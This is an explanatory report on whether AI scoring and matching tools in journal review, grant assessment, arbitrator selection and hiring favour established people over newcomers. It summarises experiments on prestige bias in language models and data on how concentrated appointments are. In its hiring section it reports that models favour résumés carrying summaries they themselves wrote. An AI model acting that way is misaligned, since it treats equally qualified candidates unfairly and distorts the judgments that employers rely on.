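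Belonging to that minority has both drawbacks and benefits. A journal review takes hours or days, usually without pay or public credit, and a young researcher might gain more by writing a paper. In return, reviewers see new work early, influence what journals publish and become known to editors. A seat on a grant panel brings more influence and looks better on a CV. Spreading journal reviews more evenly would reduce established researchers' workload, but it would help newcomers' careers only if reviewing led to other opportunities.

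The Swiss foundation measured how often its matching software agreed with human choices, but this could not show whether the software brought in new people. A publisher or funder could find out by using its own records to compare the share of newcomers before and after it adopted a tool.

### What a famous name adds to a score

The clearest way to test AI scoring is to keep the text the same and change the author details given to the model. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each. One version was anonymous, 20 carried different names and six carried different universities. Half the names belonged to top-ranked economists, and the rest were randomly generated. Four language models rated every version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows the average change in rating from the anonymous version.

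| Author information | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

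Famous names had no detectable effect on Claude's ratings, but all four models favoured MIT. With GPT-4o mini, a famous man's name added 0.39 points, more than the 0.30-point gap between papers in the top 25 journals and papers in journals ranked 51st to 75th. Random names also raised this model's ratings slightly, so fame itself probably accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.39 points.

These small differences on a six-point scale can change a paper's ranking a lot. In a related experiment by the same team, GPT-4o mini's ratings of anonymous papers had a standard deviation of 0.58. If ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, an extra 0.39 points would lift an average paper above about three-quarters of the others. A journal that accepted only the top-scoring submissions would then often choose papers by name.

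### What a long record adds

An author's publication record matters most for cumulative advantage, because earlier success builds that record. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, changing one fact about the author at a time. In one test, the author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. Depending on the model, the paper was rated higher with the long record in roughly 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, and the reverse rarely happened. Most models also rated papers higher when the author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate.

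The university had a weaker effect. When GPT-4o mini rated papers the conference had accepted, the stronger university got the higher rating in 15.3 percent of comparisons and the weaker one in 6.2 percent. The rest were ties, partly because the models had to answer in whole numbers.

The team therefore calculated finer ratings from the probabilities the model gave to each possible rating. A model that gives a 60 percent probability to a 6 and 40 percent to a 7 will normally answer 6, but its finer rating is 6.4. On accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 4.3 percent of comparisons using whole numbers and 68.6 percent using finer ratings. A funder that used finer ratings to separate close applications could make prestige matter more.

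Changes in the final decision were smaller. With one model, QwQ 32B, 21.4 percent of rejected papers became acceptances when they carried a strong university's name, compared with 17.5 percent when they carried a weak one's, so only about four percentage points of the change depended on the university.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found even smaller effects when they asked GPT-4o mini to act as both editor and reviewer. They attributed ten papers from the journal PNAS to authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known state universities nearby. A state university affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, but had no detectable effect on how often the editor rejected papers without review.

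Showing an author's name and university at all had a larger effect, reducing recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers. The study collected 402,500 responses, enough to measure small effects, but they cover only ten papers that a leading journal had already accepted. Prestige may matter more for borderline papers.

When AI models score research, a weak record may lower the score more than a strong one raises it. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, such as clarity and originality. They gave 500 abstracts two invented CVs each, one strong and one weak, and paired another 1,000 with the names of famous researchers. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The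 smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected.

The way the researchers chose abstracts for their detailed tests could explain part of this pattern. Many abstracts already had top marks and could not rise, so the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Adding a neutral CV to the same abstracts would have shown how much of the movement had nothing to do with prestige.

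### Models that do not favour the established

Alharbi found no effect of institutional prestige on AI review scores. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the authors hidden, placed at high-prestige institutions, or placed at low-prestige institutions. Qwen's average scores in these three conditions were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

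But the models' scores hardly varied with quality either. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while the two models' averages for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 8.1. Under an ordinary prompt, the models also found only 12.1 percent of the errors Alharbi had planted. Giving nearly everyone the same score leaves famous authors with little advantage, but it also makes good newcomers impossible to identify from their scores.

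Some models favour less advantaged people when the task is different. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. The models granted every request when they could. When they had to choose one person, most preferred PhD candidates to tenured professors, though Claude favoured professors when the request was for a CV. The three large commercial models also tended to favour people from poorer countries, while the two small ones favoured the Global North. Need is a natural reason to choose whom to help, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would score a grant proposal.

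### Instructions and hidden names

Telling a model to ignore prestige works only partly. Jinadu and colleagues tested two such instructions in their experiment on paper recommendations, in which swapping credentials between high- and low-prestige papers often changed a model's choice.

The milder instruction was to ignore fame, institution, h-index and citations. It reduced the share of changed choices by 5.7 percentage points among the five smaller models, but raised it by 3.9 points among the three most capable ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The increase was not statistically significant for any individual model.

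The stronger instruction reduced the share for all eight models. Unlike the milder version, it included publication venue among the things to ignore. In a pilot with three smaller models, venue had the most influence of the five cues tested and institution had almost none, so this addition may explain some of the difference between the two instructions. A manuscript under review doesn't yet have a venue, which may be why names and universities matter more in the scoring experiments.

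The study's shares of recommendations are better evidence of the effect of prestige than the number of changed choices, some of which could be noise. Across all the instructions, high-prestige papers made up 30 percent of the candidates but received 52.1 percent of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5 percent. The low-prestige papers given their credentials rose from 11.8 to 20.2 percent, about their share of the candidates. If credentials alone had decided the choice, those papers would have received more recommendations than the originally high-prestige ones, so the text evidently mattered too.

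Removing names is more reliable than asking a model to ignore them, and both Howell and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it. But even with the names removed, GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop the model from recognising the papers. A model is probably more likely to recognise work by established researchers, so hiding names could leave them with some of their advantage.

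### Which funders use AI to assess proposals?

Mistakes in grant review can do more harm than mistakes in journal review, because a rejected proposal often describes research that nobody will then do. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) credits this argument to the psychiatrist Simon Wessely. A rejected paper can still go to another journal.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funders still need evidence on how accurately language models assess proposals. Agreement with human reviewers is an unreliable test of accuracy because reviewers often disagree with one another. Earlier research on 4,000 social science proposals found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

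The 'la Caixa' Foundation already uses AI to help reject proposals, but only when two human experts agree (*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, 2026).

In a British funding call in 2026, AI removed half the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any human saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to reassess every application, according to the same publication's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Human reviewers will now judge proposals that the AI rejected, which could fill part of the gap that selective labels usually leave. If CRANE publishes the results, they could show whether the AI was more likely to reject good proposals from little-known applicants.

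UKRI, which funded that call, has promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision" in its own reforms. It is also under pressure to work faster. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that UKRI's strategy commits it to cutting processing times sharply by 2031, while some calls attract very large numbers of applications.

Other funders mainly restrict how individual reviewers may use AI. The European Research Council (ERC), a major EU funder, set out its rules in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026). Its reviewers may not use AI to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it instead of reading it, even with a model that runs on their own computer. They may use AI to look up a topic or polish the language of a review, as long as they don't disclose any of the proposal.

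Wellcome, Cancer Research UK, UKRI and several other British funders forbid reviewers from putting confidential applications into generative AI tools, under the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* (2023). They revised the statement in June 2026 and added a section on their own use of AI. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, according to thesify, a software vendor.

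Such bans may be hard to enforce. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had substantially altered up to 17 percent of sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. A reviewer who secretly pastes a whole application into an AI tool will probably include the applicant's name and CV, which produced bias in the experiments.

### Whom do the chosen reviewers favour?

A tool that chooses reviewers can also affect whose work succeeds, because reviewers differ in what they know and whom they favour. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a 2017 study of NIH grant panels, Danielle Li counted panel members as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. These members were better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their own area, but were also biased in favour of that area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their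 bias. Replacing them with more distant reviewers could therefore reduce favouritism but make the decisions worse.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Laband and Piette, who found that economics journals were more likely to accept papers by authors with ties to their editors. Those papers also tended to receive more citations. The editors may have used their connections to find good work, though the authors' reputations may have attracted some of the citations.

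At machine-learning conferences, senior reviewers called area chairs read the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that, among papers with equal review scores, those by more prestigious authors were more likely to be accepted. The gap appeared almost entirely among papers whose authors could be identified from an online preprint, and it recurred in data from ICLR 2026.

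The study then tested whether the chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If they had, the papers they accepted from those authors should have done better afterwards than the papers they accepted from prestigious authors. The researchers found no evidence that they did. The chairs may have treated a known name as a sign of quality, perhaps accurately. But this kind of test can miss unfair treatment if prestige also improves later results, as it can with citations.

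Given these findings, tools that choose reviewers by resemblance, like Reviewer Finder, probably find reviewers who understand the work well and are inclined to like it. Established authors may gain more from this than newcomers, because more potential reviewers have cited them or work on topics they helped to develop. A newcomer with an unusual topic is more likely to get reviewers who know less about it and have no reason to favour it.

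## Does AI selection of arbitrators widen or narrow the circle?

No published study has measured whether AI tools spread arbitration work more widely or concentrate it further. Appointments in investment disputes were already highly concentrated before these tools arrived. A tool's effect probably depends on whether it searches for relevant experience or ranks people by the number of cases they have had.

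### How arbitrators get their seats

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept the decision of one or more arbitrators. A dispute between a foreign investor and a state normally has three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the third, who presides, is chosen by the parties, the first two arbitrators, or the institution running the case. The tribunal exists only for that dispute, so arbitrators have to be chosen again for the next one.

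Clients mostly follow their lawyers' advice, and lawyers have reasons to suggest a proven name. The losing side can rarely undo a bad result. At the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), for example, it can seek annulment on only five narrow grounds. Each side also wants an arbitrator who will be persuasive in private discussions with the other two, which is hard to judge from a CV. A lawyer will probably have to explain choosing an unknown arbitrator who performs badly, but few clients would question the choice of a famous one.

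*Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI* (Esnou, 2025) reports that practitioners on one panel sometimes favoured a less established, "hungrier" arbitrator who might put more time into the case. They still expected that arbitrator to have issued a few awards (the tribunals' final decisions), so this exception does little to help someone seeking a first appointment.

### Concentration before AI

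Puig (2014), in *Social Capital in the Arbitration Market*, mapped 1,463 appointments to ICSID tribunals and interviewed 12 arbitrators and 25 practitioners. He found a tightly connected core and a pattern consistent with preferential attachment, in which people appointed early kept benefiting from their standing. He suggested that a cautious culture and mental shortcuts favour the arbitrators at the centre, but he also lists a rival explanation, that insiders use private information and cultural barriers to keep newcomers out. As with Merton's Nobel laureates, we can't tell from the pattern alone how much is due to earlier appointments and how much to ability.

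Being chosen is an unusually visible credential in investment arbitration. Puig quotes the arbitration lawyer Eric Schwartz as saying that confidentiality makes it hard to get publicity for commercial cases, but "with investment arbitrations, you can boast". Being chosen should therefore improve an arbitrator's record, the third link of the loop, more than it does in commercial arbitration.

In *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, Langford, Behn and Lie (2017) assembled a larger dataset of 1,039 cases, including many outside ICSID. Of the 629 arbitrators, 25 (4 percent) held 991 of the 2,676 appointments (37 percent). The individual totals listed in the paper add up to 943, which would make the share 35 percent. The 25 averaged about 40 appointments each, and everyone else averaged fewer than three.

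Many of the leading arbitrators were appointed mainly by one side. Brigitte Stern had the most appointments, 88, of which 82 came from states defending claims. Investors made 50 of Charles Brower's 52. Others, such as Pierre Tercier, mostly served as tribunal presidents. A newcomer therefore faces several separate markets, each with its own favourites.

The type of appointer may matter too. ICSID fills every seat on the committees that hear requests for annulment. The 25 held 50 of those seats, which is about a fifth if each of the 90 committees had three members, compared with more than a third of all other seats. Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected the 25 by their total appointments, most of which were to other seats. Still, the gap suggests that an institution may be more willing than lawyers to choose arbitrators who are appointed less often.

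The lawyers who advise on appointments are also a small group. Langford and colleagues call them the "key gatekeepers" of the system. In their data, 2,699 lawyers had represented a party, but one of the busiest 25 appeared, on average, in every second case. Three people, Stanimir Alexandrov, Jan Paulsson and James Crawford, were among both the 25 busiest lawyers and the 25 most-appointed arbitrators. A tool that changed the habits of a few dozen lawyers could therefore affect a large share of appointments.

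### First-time appointees

More recent figures show few newcomers. ICSID reports 240 appointments in calendar 2025, with 13 percent, or about 31, going to people with no earlier ICSID appointment. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the share was 8 percent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, down from 13 percent the year before. The firm said the trend raises questions about how quickly the pool is growing beyond an established cohort.

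The drop may be partly due to chance. If each fiscal year had about 240 appointments, the number of newcomers fell from about 31 to 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time. The calendar-year figure also overlaps with fiscal 2026 by six months, so the two figures don't cover separate periods.

The longer trend is also hard to interpret. In the data compiled by Langford and colleagues, 629 people shared 2,676 appointments, so about 24 percent of appointments were somebody's first. That share was bound to fall as the pool of previous appointees grew. The official figure may also overstate how many beginners get in, because a first-time appointee at ICSID may be a veteran of commercial arbitration.

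AI is an unlikely cause of these low figures, since the newcomer share can fall without it. In *AI arbitrator selection tools and diversity on arbitral panels*, Reynolds and Melendez point out that first-time appointments at the London Court of International Arbitration dropped from 17 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2018. They wrote before any AI tool for appointing arbitrators had reached the market. An auditor who saw a similar drop after an institution adopted a tool could not assume the tool had caused it.

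### Three tools and their data

The American Arbitration Association's tool, AAAi Panelist Search, can find only people the association has already admitted to its roster. The international division's roster alone has more than 725 arbitrators and mediators. Case managers were the tool's first users, and the association planned to let parties in some cases search directly from December 2024.

The tool uses semantic search, which matches text by similar meaning instead of identical words. Esnou gives the example of the international division's system, which links "energy" to terms such as "oil and gas" and "renewables" when it scans arbitrators' CVs. That system also checks for conflicts of interest and tracks how many current cases each arbitrator has.

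Jus Mundi, a Paris company, draws on a much wider pool but needs public records of a person's work. It serves more than 700 arbitration teams, according to a March 2026 press release on its own news site, Daily Jus. Its directory, Jus Connect, uses AI to extract information from awards and court proceedings to enforce them, then adds data from arbitral institutions. The profiles cover people's cases, industries, languages and professional connections.

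A directory like this helps lawyers research candidates they find. Jus Mundi has also been developing a tool that recommends candidates for a given case, but has been slow to release it. At Paris Arbitration Week in 2026, Alexandre Vagenheim of Jus Mundi said that concerns about diversity were part of the reason. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2026 PAW* (2026) reports that staff still had to add women by hand, even when they had prompted for inclusive results. Jus Mundi announced a private beta of AI arbitrator search on 27 October 2026.

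A third project, Arbitrator Intelligence, tried to collect information that awards leave out. At the end of a case, it asked participants to fill in a questionnaire about matters such as document production, costs, interim relief and how long the award took. It had more than 600 responses by early 2019, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Drrrrum Roll Please* (2019). It planned to turn them into reports on individual arbitrators that lawyers, parties and institutions could get, usually for a fee. The project closed in 2024 after reaching what Esnou's article calls a "financial and commercial ceiling".

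### Would better information help newer arbitrators?

Catherine Rogers, the legal scholar behind Arbitrator Intelligence, argued that AI selection would widen the circle. She said lawyers return to familiar names because they know too little about anyone else. Cases are often confidential, so lawyers ask colleagues, who recommend arbitrators they have seen at work. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrator Intelligence is Dead, Long Live Arbitrator Intelligence* (2024) adds that relying on personal recommendations hinders diversity, and that large firms have more private information than small ones.

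This claim is plausible but incomplete, because a lawyer who picks a famous arbitrator to avoid blame would still have that motive even with perfect information about every arbitrator.

The argument also depends on a database being able to supply the missing facts. This is its weakest premise, because those facts come mainly from cases, and younger arbitrators have sat in far fewer of them, as conceded in the same Kluwer post. Their published awards are scarcer still, and publication is incomplete even for experienced arbitrators. At the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a major arbitral institution, any party can object to the release of an award, though the ICC leaves arbitrators' names in the awards it does publish.

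Questionnaires have the same limitation. If the 600 responses had followed the pattern of appointments that Langford and colleagues found, the 25 leading arbitrators would have had about nine responses each, and the other 604 would have had fewer than one on average. Someone who had never sat would have had none.

Rogers then argues that a comparison on objective criteria would show some newer arbitrators to be as good as established ones. Reynolds and Melendez reply that this depends on what the lawyer wants to know. If the lawyer wants to predict how someone will decide, a long track record makes the prediction more accurate. Suppose a newer arbitrator has ruled for the investor in two of three awards and a veteran in 27 of 40, about two-thirds of the time in each case. The newer arbitrator's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent, while the veteran's is probably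 between 51 and 81 percent. An investor's lawyer who dislikes uncertainty will choose the veteran. Prediction tools could therefore strengthen lawyers' habit of reappointing arbitrators with long records of ruling mostly for one side.

Finally, lawyers would have to act on the comparison and appoint the newer candidate. Esnou's panel agreed that emotional intelligence, work ethic and skill in managing a case strongly influence the choice, and no current database captures these well. Word of mouth may therefore keep much of its influence, no matter how good the data become.

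Reynolds and Melendez suggest that AI could get around the shortage of awards by looking for evidence of a candidate's views in articles and domestic decisions. This would help professors and former judges, who have written a lot, but not a capable practitioner who has published nothing. It would also require lawyers or institutions to make diversity an explicit goal, since accurate prediction alone is no reason to prefer the thinner evidence.

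The argument is therefore strongest for arbitrators who have several good awards but are not yet famous. Better information could also count against some leading arbitrators, for example by showing that they are overbooked or slow. A database of past cases offers little to people seeking a first appointment and may make their lack of a record more conspicuous.

Wider access to information could also concentrate appointments. Today, a small firm without inside knowledge may appoint an arbitrator it has met locally. If it and hundreds of other firms use the same database, each will make a better-informed choice, but they may all choose from the same few names.

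### Matching a case or ranking a career

Suppose two arbitrators on a roster have both decided a dispute about undersea cables. One has sat in 40 other cases and the other in two. A tool that matches the text of their CVs to a request for undersea cable experience could score them about equally. A tool that ranks candidates by past appointments would always put the more experienced arbitrator first, and each new appointment would increase that arbitrator's lead. In the model of Anna and Ben, the text match behaves like a low γ and the ranking like a very high one.

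Matching still gives veterans some advantage, because a longer CV matches more requests. But a newcomer can improve a thin CV by describing relevant work in detail, which Esnou reports is increasingly important. The drawback is that the tool may reward people who are good at writing CVs.

A closed roster also means that candidates compete partly for admission to it. If the association admits few people who have never served as arbitrators, even an even-handed search of the roster will leave most beginners out. Such lists are common elsewhere. Feng and Shen (2025) explain in *Selecting arbitrators by AI* that Chinese law requires arbitration institutions to keep relatively closed lists.

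Jus Connect's annual rankings are closer to the opposite design. They are based on the track records in its profiles, which numbered more than 86,000 when Daily Jus (2025) announced that year's edition. Practitioners don't need to apply, and according to the announcement, the best way to rise is to keep their track record as complete as possible. An appointment can thus lead to a published award, a fuller profile and a higher ranking, which may attract the next appointment. That would complete all four links of the loop if lawyers choose from the rankings, but nobody has measured how often they do. The company's new search tool may also rank people differently.

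Other information can offset the advantage of a long record. The association's international division considers arbitrators' current workload and fees, and has a goal of 30 percent diversity across gender, race and ethnicity. Feng and Shen suggest, in a theoretical argument they did not test, that an AI system could adjust appointments automatically when some arbitrators have too many cases and others too few.

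### Speed is not spread

The American Arbitration Association's published results are mostly about convenience. Linda Beyea, who works there, told a panel in 2025 that the tool reportedly cut the time case managers spend preparing lists by up to 55 percent, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Today to Tomorrow* (2025). A faster search could let case managers consider more people, or it could simply produce the usual names sooner.

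Beyea also said that case managers felt less biased when they used the tool and were finding people they would not normally have found. This bears more directly on concentration, but it is users' testimony, relayed by the institution that offers the tool. She did not say how many new people they found, how many of those had never been appointed, or how many were later appointed.

It also seems to conflict with the association's earlier statement that the tool's results closely matched the choices of experienced case managers. If the match was very close, the tool can't have changed the lists much. Both statements could be true if, say, eight names in ten matched and the other two were unfamiliar. Without the numbers, we can't tell from either statement whether the circle widened.

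The evidence from Jus Mundi is just as limited. Staff had to add women by hand, which suggests that the tool's recommendations were skewed toward men and that inclusive prompts did not fully correct this. But Vagenheim gave no counts, and a list with more women does not necessarily include more newcomers.

Jus Mundi and JAMS, an American provider of arbitration services, have openly debated this lack of evidence. *Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, March 2026) describes a mock hearing they held on AI selection. Robert Mahari of Stanford, who argued for using AI, said that any claim that it reduces the concentration of repeat appointments must be demonstrable. Otherwise, he said, automation may entrench existing patterns while appearing objective. The tribunal also asked whether AI selection should become compulsory if it proved fairer. The cautious answer was that the evidence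 is still incomplete and that parties should not have to accept a method they never agreed to.

### What an audit would have to disclose

An auditor would need the tool's lists and lists made without it for the same cases. The American Arbitration Association probably has both, because its 2024 test compared the tool's results with case managers' own selections. For each person on either list, the association would have to disclose the number of earlier appointments and the rank the tool gave them. It could replace names with code numbers to protect the arbitrators and the parties.

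Even a test of 300 cases could be informative. With ten names on each list, it would produce 3,000 names from the tool and 3,000 from case managers, slightly more than the minimum in the earlier example of a publisher's trial. The auditor would also need the make-up of the whole roster, to see whether newcomers were left off the lists despite being on the roster or had never been admitted to it.

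The lists show only which candidates the tool recommends. To learn whether people follow its recommendations, the auditor would need to know who was appointed in each case, who appointed them, and which names staff had added or removed by hand. The mock tribunal's proposed safeguards would help, since they include the power to add candidates and a written explanation whenever someone follows or departs from the ranking.

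The last requirement is several years of follow-up to test whether being listed leads to later appointments. The association has handled more than eight million cases of all kinds since 1926, so it may be one of the few institutions large enough for this. ICSID, with about 240 appointments a year, is too small. For Jus Mundi, the best time to start keeping such records is during the private beta, because once most firms use the tool, few shortlists made without it will be available for comparison.

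## What do hiring algorithms do to candidates without an established record?

In recent experiments, language models that score job applicants often penalise a short record heavily, while a famous university or former employer usually matters much less. Newcomers may face a greater danger when many employers use the same or similar models, because one scoring mistake can then lead all of them to reject a candidate.

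### What does a résumé screener predict?

A résumé screener scores applications to help a recruiter decide whom to interview. Developers who train one on an employer's past applications have to choose which outcome it should predict.

Developers could train a hiring algorithm to predict whether a recruiter would invite an applicant to an interview. Every past applicant was either invited or not, so there is plenty of data, but the model learns the recruiters' habits along with their good judgment. If recruiters rarely invited people without experience, the model will give such people low scores, even if many would have done the job well.

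An algorithm trained to predict who got the job also learns the preferences of later interviewers. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* that Amazon scrapped a tool trained on its past hiring. Men had dominated some of the company's technical jobs, and the tool marked down résumés that included the word "women".

Later performance, such as sales or a manager's rating, is closer to what the employer wants to know. But the employer sees it only for people it hired, a problem called selective labels. Employees with impressive CVs may also get better projects and more patient managers, so the performance data can reflect old advantages too. An employer could fill some of the gap in its data by interviewing people the model is unsure about, an approach researchers have tested on a Fortune 500 company's data.

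An employer using a general-purpose language model may write a prompt without training the model. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash how likely a client was to hire each candidate. To answer, the model has to guess what a recruiter would do, so it may reproduce recruiters' habits without having seen any employer's records.

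### Which parts of a record change the score?

Hoffmann and colleagues work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that already uses this model. They generated 10,800 profiles of web developers, with every combination of the features they wanted to test, and paired each with 16 project descriptions that asked for five years' experience. The table shows how some differences from a strong profile changed the score out of 10.

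| Difference from the strong profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No past projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those requested | −0.7 |
| One past project on the platform | −0.56 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Small former employer instead of a large one | −0.04 |

The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so an empty platform history lowered a freelancer's score by nearly one standard deviation. A single past project removed about half of that penalty. Nine years of experience instead of five added only 0.07 points. As with the Kickstarter donations, the first success seems to matter far more than later ones. This kind of tool could help freelancers find a first project, but it gives low scores to those who don't have one yet.

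Clients may give a platform history as much weight as the model does. Hoffmann and colleagues explain how to run the same test on human recruiters but have not yet run it, so the results can't show whether the model amplifies the advantage of experienced freelancers.

University names have had smaller effects. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score identically qualified candidates from two prestigious universities and two little-known ones. In the hiring scenarios, prestige added 0.16 points out of 10, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.29.

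They then varied where the candidate had published, in scenarios that also included loans and research grants. A paper in Nature rather than in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits added 1.94 points, while a degree from MIT rather than from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador added 0.34. The Nature paper helped Guayaquil's graduates slightly more than MIT's, perhaps because MIT's already had high scores. A famous publication can therefore make up for a degree from an obscure university, but this doesn't help candidates who have no publications.

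Iso and colleagues tested 12 models on résumés that listed different kinds of American colleges. Llama 3.1 showed detectable educational bias in 40 percent of occupations, but its average scores for Ivy League graduates and for graduates of women's or historically Black colleges differed by less than 0.04 points on a ten-point scale. The differences were close to zero for GPT-4o.

Small differences can still change a yes-or-no decision. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) swapped prestige cues, such as MIT for "State University", and found that 10.9 percent of hiring decisions changed. Trivial rewording changed about 5 percent of decisions across all the subjects they tested. The hiring figure comes from only about 110 comparisons, roughly 12 of which changed the decision, and it counts changes in either direction.

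Basu and Chakraborty also had models extract facts from each application into a fixed form, then let a simple set of rules make the decision. With this method, swapping cues changed none of the hiring decisions. This keeps a university's name from influencing the result, but it would not help beginners if a rule required five years' experience.

Evidence on career gaps is weaker. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models all agreed that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, but a model that gives this answer might still rank such a candidate lower.

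Models can also reward wording that has nothing to do with a person's record. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models favor résumés with summaries they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own, according to a summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026). Beginners can gain this advantage as easily as veterans, but only if they know or guess which model the employer uses.

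### Race, gender and age

Tests for racial and gender bias usually change the applicant's name but not the record. When Basu and Chakraborty swapped names and other signs of race or gender, hiring decisions changed no more often than after trivial rewording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that many models score women higher than men. These results provide little evidence about how models treat newcomers, since a model can treat Black and white graduates alike and reject both for lack of experience.

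A long career is not always an advantage either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) changed applicants' graduation years but left their jobs and skills the same. All ten chat models they tested favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

### When AI helps people with weaker résumés

AI can help newcomers by giving recruiters evidence that isn't in a résumé. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Together* with an AI system that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report.

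Recruiters who saw the report shortlisted people whose résumé scores averaged 5.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of the people other recruiters shortlisted. Yet 46 percent of their choices passed a final interview, compared with 29 percent of the other recruiters' choices, with a manager who did not know which recruiters had chosen them. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that developed the AI interview.

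In a second experiment, Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by their AI interview instead of their résumé. The third of applicants who rose most in the ranking had an average of 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who rose least. Part of this shift is automatic, because people already at the top of the résumé ranking can't rise. But data on earlier applicants also suggest that the interview adds most when a résumé contains little information. In pairs of junior candidates where one passed the final interview and the other failed, a prediction based on the usual information ranked the one who passed higher 62 percent of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79 percent. For other candidates, it raised the figure from 78 to 86 percent.

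However, about 75 percent of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues estimate that each hour the interview saved recruiters took about 53 hours of applicants' time. Each extra year of experience slightly raised an applicant's chance of dropping out, so beginners were not the most likely to leave.

A screener that reads only résumés can also favour established candidates less than recruiters do. Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill in which a machine-learning screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did and selected more people with nontraditional backgrounds for interviews.

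### Ten employers with one screener

Suppose ten employers each mistakenly reject half of all good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good candidate is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If they all use the same screener and it gives her the same score each time, the chance is one in two.

Good candidates get five interviews on average whether the ten employers decide independently or share a screener. Nearly all of them get at least one interview when the employers decide independently, but with a shared screener, half get ten and the other half get none. If five employers used one screener and five used another with independent errors, a quarter of good candidates would get none.

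Getting no interviews especially harms a beginner, who needs a first job to build a record. It also leaves a mistaken rejection uncorrected. If ten employers decided independently, at least one would probably interview her and might hire her, and her work would then give the others evidence of her ability.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, that ratio is 512. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

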